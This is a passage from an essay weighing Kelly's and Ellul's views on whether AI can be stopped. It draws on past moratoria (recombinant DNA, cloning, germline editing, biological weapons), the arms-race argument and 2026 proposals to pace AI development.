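Kelly knows that technology does harm. He mentions the 1.2 million people who die in car accidents each year and says that new technologies create more problems than they solve. He still thinks the balance is slightly positive, because each invention also gives people more choices. A person born before the piano existed, for example, could not have become a pianist, however talented. But having more choices does not answer Ellul's complaint that people had lost the ability to judge technique by any standard of their own.

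At the end of *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, Kelly imagines Ellul replying that human progress reduces human autonomy. Kelly accepts this loss, arguing that human nature is not fixed or sacred and that people are themselves partly a product of technology. But this makes his optimism hard to test, because if technology changes what people want, their later approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them. Kelly also treats an increase in options as both the direction of the technium and the measure of its goodness, which is close to what Ellul meant when he said that technique supplies its own morality.

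Reviewers have objected to the idea that technology has a purpose. Joseph Reagle (2010), in a review also titled *What Technology Wants*, calls the technium both deterministic and "teleonomic," meaning that it behaves as if it had a goal. He notes that Kelly bases this on a view of biological evolution as progress, which Kelly admits is unorthodox. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom Kelly discusses at length, thought that evolution would turn out differently if it started again. Reagle's main complaint is that Kelly barely engages with decades of earlier argument about technological determinism.

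A reviewer in American Scientist wrote that for Kelly technology "has intentions." Kelly denies this, saying that when he writes that technology "wants" something, he means it has unconscious tendencies. But a tendency toward complexity is not a reason to encourage complexity, though Kelly often writes as if it were.

### What people can still choose

Kelly admires the Amish, who decide as a community which technologies to accept. They discuss how an invention might affect their common life, then watch what happens when a few families use it. If they dislike the results, the elders can ban it, and they keep reviewing old decisions, such as those about cars and telephones. Kelly considers this more scientific than the way most people buy gadgets. The practice also resembles Ellul's idea of non-power, since the Amish refuse many things they could use.

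However, Kelly recommends the Amish way only for individuals and small groups. He thinks the Amish benefit from inventions that other people develop, and that if everyone lived as they do, people would have fewer possibilities. He advises people to keep their own technology to a minimum while helping to increase the amount in the world. Ellul would have found this compromise strange, because it leaves the technical system growing while a few people protect themselves from it.

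Kelly rejects moratoria for the same reason. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked researchers to give up dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Kelly answered in the book that this was "exactly the wrong thing to do," and he included artificial intelligence among the technologies people should develop and try out. He argues that nobody can predict most of an invention's effects until many people use it, so society should watch it constantly, correct harm quickly, and find better uses for it instead of banning it. On this view, people could choose whether an AI system is open or proprietary, for example, but not whether it exists.

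This advice depends on people correcting mistakes in time, and Kelly himself gives a reason to doubt that they can. He says that technologies that copy themselves can quickly turn small errors into large ones, which makes it harder to test them as they develop. He also asks what control people would have over artificial minds that design smarter ones. He hopes that people can train such systems much as parents raise children. If they can't, even an early trial might cause harm that nobody can correct.

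Kelly's best example of redirection also involves a prohibition. He says DDT was an ecological disaster on cotton fields but valuable inside houses, where it killed the mosquitoes that spread malaria. To get only the second use, a government has to stop farmers from spraying it. Similarly, a state could forbid certain AI training runs and permit other work on AI.

### Using Kelly's argument under Ellul's name

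The claim that AI is a stage every advanced civilization must reach comes from Kelly, and a writer who cites Ellul for it has misattributed it. The two accounts have different implications for what people could do about AI. On Ellul's account, a change in people's beliefs could alter the course of technique. Kelly treats the general course of technology as part of nature, so people can only prepare for it and influence the details.

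Kelly's evidence of simultaneous invention does not strengthen Ellul's case. It concerns how people discover things, while Ellul was mostly interested in why they feel obliged to use them. A government could accept that somebody will eventually discover how to build an AI system and still refuse to let anyone deploy it. Explaining why it probably wouldn't refuse requires Ellul's account of power and efficiency, which the history of the lightbulb does not confirm.

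Borrowing Kelly's optimism changes the conclusion even more. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, Kelly agrees with Ellul that technology is "a kind of fate," but adds that it is taking people where they would like to go anyway. In the book, he concludes that people can shape technology only by taking part in it. Ellul rejected the same demand to take part, which he heard in the saying "You can't stop progress."

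## Do past moratoria and regulation show that AI can be stopped?

People who want a pause answer that societies have stopped dangerous technologies before. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its letter that society "has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects. It listed four examples in a note: human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (in which scientists may make microbes more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

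Some of these examples are weak precedents. Eugenics was more a social policy than a technology, and governments sterilized people in its name for decades before giving it up. The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 but lifted the restriction three years later. Cloning and germline changes are stronger precedents because governments banned them before they became common.

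Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, compares AI with chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, which governments regulate heavily. But regulators did not stop any of these industries. Drug approval comes closest to what the signatories wanted, since a company may not sell a medicine until the regulator approves it. Bengio also says that countries regulated nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. The nuclear treaties probably slowed the spread of the weapons, though nine countries now have them. Bengio saw only a slim hope that the letter would persuade the companies, but he compared it with efforts against climate change, where partial success still prevents some harm.

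A 2023 editorial in the Catholic magazine Commonweal argued against the "lazy fatalism" of American discussions about technology. It favoured a moratorium on deploying AI, which Gary Marcus, one of the letter's signatories, had proposed to a Senate subcommittee that May. Congress could use the time to set up an agency to oversee the industry. Unlike the letter's proposal, the moratorium would let laboratories go on training new systems. It is also closer to Ellul's main concern, which was how technology is used.

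### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They made the request in a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One kind of experiment would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. The biologists admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

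The request was not legally binding. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed it. Berg had already held back an experiment of his own with a tumour virus after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory workers.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, and most agreed that the research should resume under strict precautions. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment and kept a few experiments on hold, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, issued formal guidelines in July 1976. These required some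 experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various laws but passed none.

Researchers later found that the dangers were small, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the research went on to produce human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

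The institute cited this moratorium as its precedent, and both requests were for a voluntary, temporary pause limited to certain experiments. But in 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications, so a laboratory that waited lost no customers, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. In 2023 the AI companies had products and investors, and no single funder had similar power over them. The biologists' moratorium refutes the claim that fear of the consequences never stops scientists, but it is little evidence about a permanent halt, because the biologists did not seek one.

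### Cloning and gene-edited children

The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments banned the cloning of human beings. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. The bans may not be the only reason, since most attempts to clone animals fail and few parents would have any use for the procedure.

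More people have a reason to want heritable gene editing, in which doctors alter an embryo and then start a pregnancy with it, because it might spare their children a serious inherited disease. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that the organizers of an international summit in 2015 said nobody should attempt heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. The organizers supported laboratory research on embryos, with oversight.

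In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos anyway, altering a gene called CCR5 in the hope of protecting the children of an HIV-positive father from the virus. A court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000 (China Daily, *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing*, 2019). By then three edited children had been born. China later amended its civil and criminal codes to forbid the implantation of edited embryos.

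So one determined scientist could break the rule, but the breach led China to strengthen it. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, none of which allowed heritable editing and 70 of which had clear policies against it. They also mention Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but had not gone ahead because the Russian authorities had not approved it. His case is better evidence than the survey that the restraint works, because he had a reason to edit embryos and was willing to do it.

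But the restraint has weakened. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted." The laboratory work never stopped. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes new experiments on human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. A ban on use that leaves research alone becomes harder to defend as the research succeeds, and a moratorium on deploying AI would have the same weakness.

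### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, with no end date. It binds governments, and Imperiale and Casadevall counted 188 of them in 2025. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in November 1969, and soon destroyed its stockpiles.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and cheated on an enormous scale. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven of them were ready to produce biological agents in wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year. Western governments learned the truth from a Soviet laboratory director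 who defected in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Talks on access to the Russian military laboratories collapsed in 1996, so nobody outside Russia can be certain that the work ended.

Britain's draft of the treaty had included inspections and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both. That left the treaty with no means of verification, so the breach is poor evidence that states will always defeat a verified agreement. It does show that a government can hide a breach for nearly two decades when there are no inspections.

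The United States gave up a class of weapons while its main rival was expanding production. When it found this out, it pressed the Soviets to stop instead of rebuilding its own arsenal. It could do so partly because it had nuclear weapons, but the rivalry still did not force it to resume production. Fear of the Americans does not easily explain the Soviet decision either. American agencies had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the reports had made no difference.

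### Grace and Maas on restraint

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a general case for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three months before the pause letter. She observes that people who expect a machine to destroy humanity often propose to build a safer machine first, and argues that they should at least consider not building the dangerous one. She noticed a double standard among her colleagues, who made an enormous effort to solve the technical problem of AI safety because it looked so hard, but gave up on slowing AI down because that looked hard too. Her argument shows that difficulty alone is a bad reason to dismiss a slowdown, though not that a slowdown would succeed.

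Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states and companies have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. He later described a list of about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more investigation.

The list has the opposite bias to Kelly's survey of prohibitions, which left out every ban still in force. Maas was looking for restraint, but a technology can go unbuilt or unused for other reasons. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor, which is not evidence of restraint. A useful precedent for AI would be a technology that worked and that somebody badly wanted, but that people chose not to build or use. Even a few such cases would refute the claim that every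 feasible technology gets built. They would not show how likely restraint is, because that also requires counting the attempts at restraint that failed.

### The arms-race argument

Many people who think AI is unstoppable have never read Ellul and do not rely on his ideas. They argue that whoever builds the most capable AI will gain a large economic and military advantage. A country or company that stops will lose this advantage to a rival, and the world will be no safer because the rival will build the same systems. Each competitor therefore continues, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

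The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek used this reasoning in a 2023 column in the Taipei Times. He wrote that laboratories in China, India and Russia would keep working during the pause, "perhaps in secret," which made a global public debate inconceivable. He gave no evidence for this, and people can debate a technology in public while others work on it in private. He also accused the signatories of wanting a deal between governments and technology companies that would keep power where it was. If such a deal is possible, competition need not continue forever, and his real objection is to the people who would control it.

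Žižek also calls the letter an attempt at "prohibiting the impossible." He means that human beings try to forbid a post-human future because they cannot take part in it, not that no ban could work.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry about rivals by arguing that six months would be too short for other countries to catch up. That may be true of a single short pause by developers with a comfortable lead, but the argument doesn't apply to a pause that lasts years.

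The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained the mechanism behind the argument, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies adopt different technologies and organize themselves differently to use them. Where military and economic competition is intense, societies that adopt more powerful combinations of technology and organization tend to conquer the others, take their markets or frighten them into imitation. Over a long enough period, technology seems to have determined history, although people made real choices at every step. Dafoe thinks this pattern is easier to see across centuries and continents than in a single workshop, where historians rightly find that designers and users could have acted differently.

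Japan, one of Kelly's cases, fits this account. Its rulers could let guns fall out of use while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, but they rearmed quickly once Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

Dafoe's mechanism works even if nobody values efficiency. A government that cared nothing for it would still have to build the weapons its neighbours were building or risk defeat. Heystee's remark that the more efficient side wins wars and markets appears in an essay on Ellul, but it is Dafoe's argument. The two theories predict different things if the rivalry disappears. Under a single world government, or a treaty whose members could all verify one another's compliance, the pressure Dafoe describes would ease. Ellul would expect the officials of that world government to keep choosing the most efficient method, because they would recognize no other standard.

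In principle, then, a verified agreement could answer the arms-race argument. Whether it would hold depends on how dangerous the parties think AI is. Suppose two governments have stopped and one is considering restarting in secret. If all goes well, it gains an advantage worth *V*, but with probability *p* its system causes a catastrophe that does it harm *L*. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*. A government that considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as the advantage is good should keep to the agreement once *p* exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If it thinks the risk is lower, the agreement will need inspections and penalties to deter it from cheating.

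Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the eventual winner might be the AI system rather than either competitor. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat. But it would still need to know that the other side had stopped, since its own restraint offers little protection if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

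Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in a New York Times interview quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *Hinton & Me* that only global regulation would stop the AI race. He thought such regulation might be impossible, because companies and countries could work on AI in secret in a way they could not with nuclear weapons. This is probably too pessimistic about the largest systems. A laboratory can make biological agents in an ordinary-looking building, whereas training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for. But detection gets harder over time, as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so an agreement that counted only chips would slowly stop working.

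### Pacing proposals and binding rules in 2026

By 2026 some people in the AI industry were asking for government help to slow AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he opposes a general pause. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

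These proposals fit the arms-race argument better than they fit Ellul's. In 2023, Bengio suspected that many people in the companies wanted regulation to remove the advantage that less cautious firms had gained. A large company might also support a rule that it could meet more easily than smaller competitors could. Whatever the companies' motives, a letter and an essay do not stop AI development by themselves.

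The European Union has shown that a government can put binding limits on AI, but not yet that one can stop its development. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies that sell in Europe can't decline these rules as they declined the pause letter. But the rules mainly cover what companies sell. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and continue training its successor elsewhere, and the AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

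### What would count against Ellul?

An Ellulian can accept all of these cases and reply that technique as a whole kept growing. The biologists ended their moratorium by adopting containment levels, safety committees and weakened bacteria, which are further techniques. The United States gave up germ weapons but kept its nuclear ones. A treaty on AI would need chip registries and inspectors. This reply uses Ellul's distinction between single technologies and the whole system, and it is a fairly accurate account of what happened.

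But an Ellulian could give the same reply even after a worldwide ban on AI, by pointing to the efficiency of the police who enforced it. A writer for the Cosmos Institute makes a similar complaint about people who think technological development is preordained, calling their belief "more akin to faith than law." Unlike Ellul, those people also think nobody is to blame for the results. But his claim about the whole system is no easier to test than theirs unless somebody says in advance what would refute it.

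One way to test Ellul's view is to look at why people refuse a technology. Ellul claimed that modern people no longer accept any moral standard from outside technique. This claim would be hard to defend if a large modern society gave up an effective, safe and profitable method simply because people thought it wrong, and kept refusing it for decades. The Amish do something like this, but a defender of Ellul could call them too small and unusual to matter. Refusals by whole countries in several unrelated fields would be much harder to dismiss.

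Heritable gene editing may test Ellul's view that moral objections count for little. Official bodies have objected to it mainly on the technical ground that it is not yet safe, though the 2015 summit also asked for a consensus. Ellul will look right if clinics begin to offer it as soon as the safety problems are solved, and wrong if governments go on forbidding it after that.

Most proposals for slowing AI have not set up such a test, because they would let developers continue once a system was safe enough. But the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 and more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If the scientists were satisfied and governments kept the ban because the public still did not want the technology,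 that would be evidence against Ellul.
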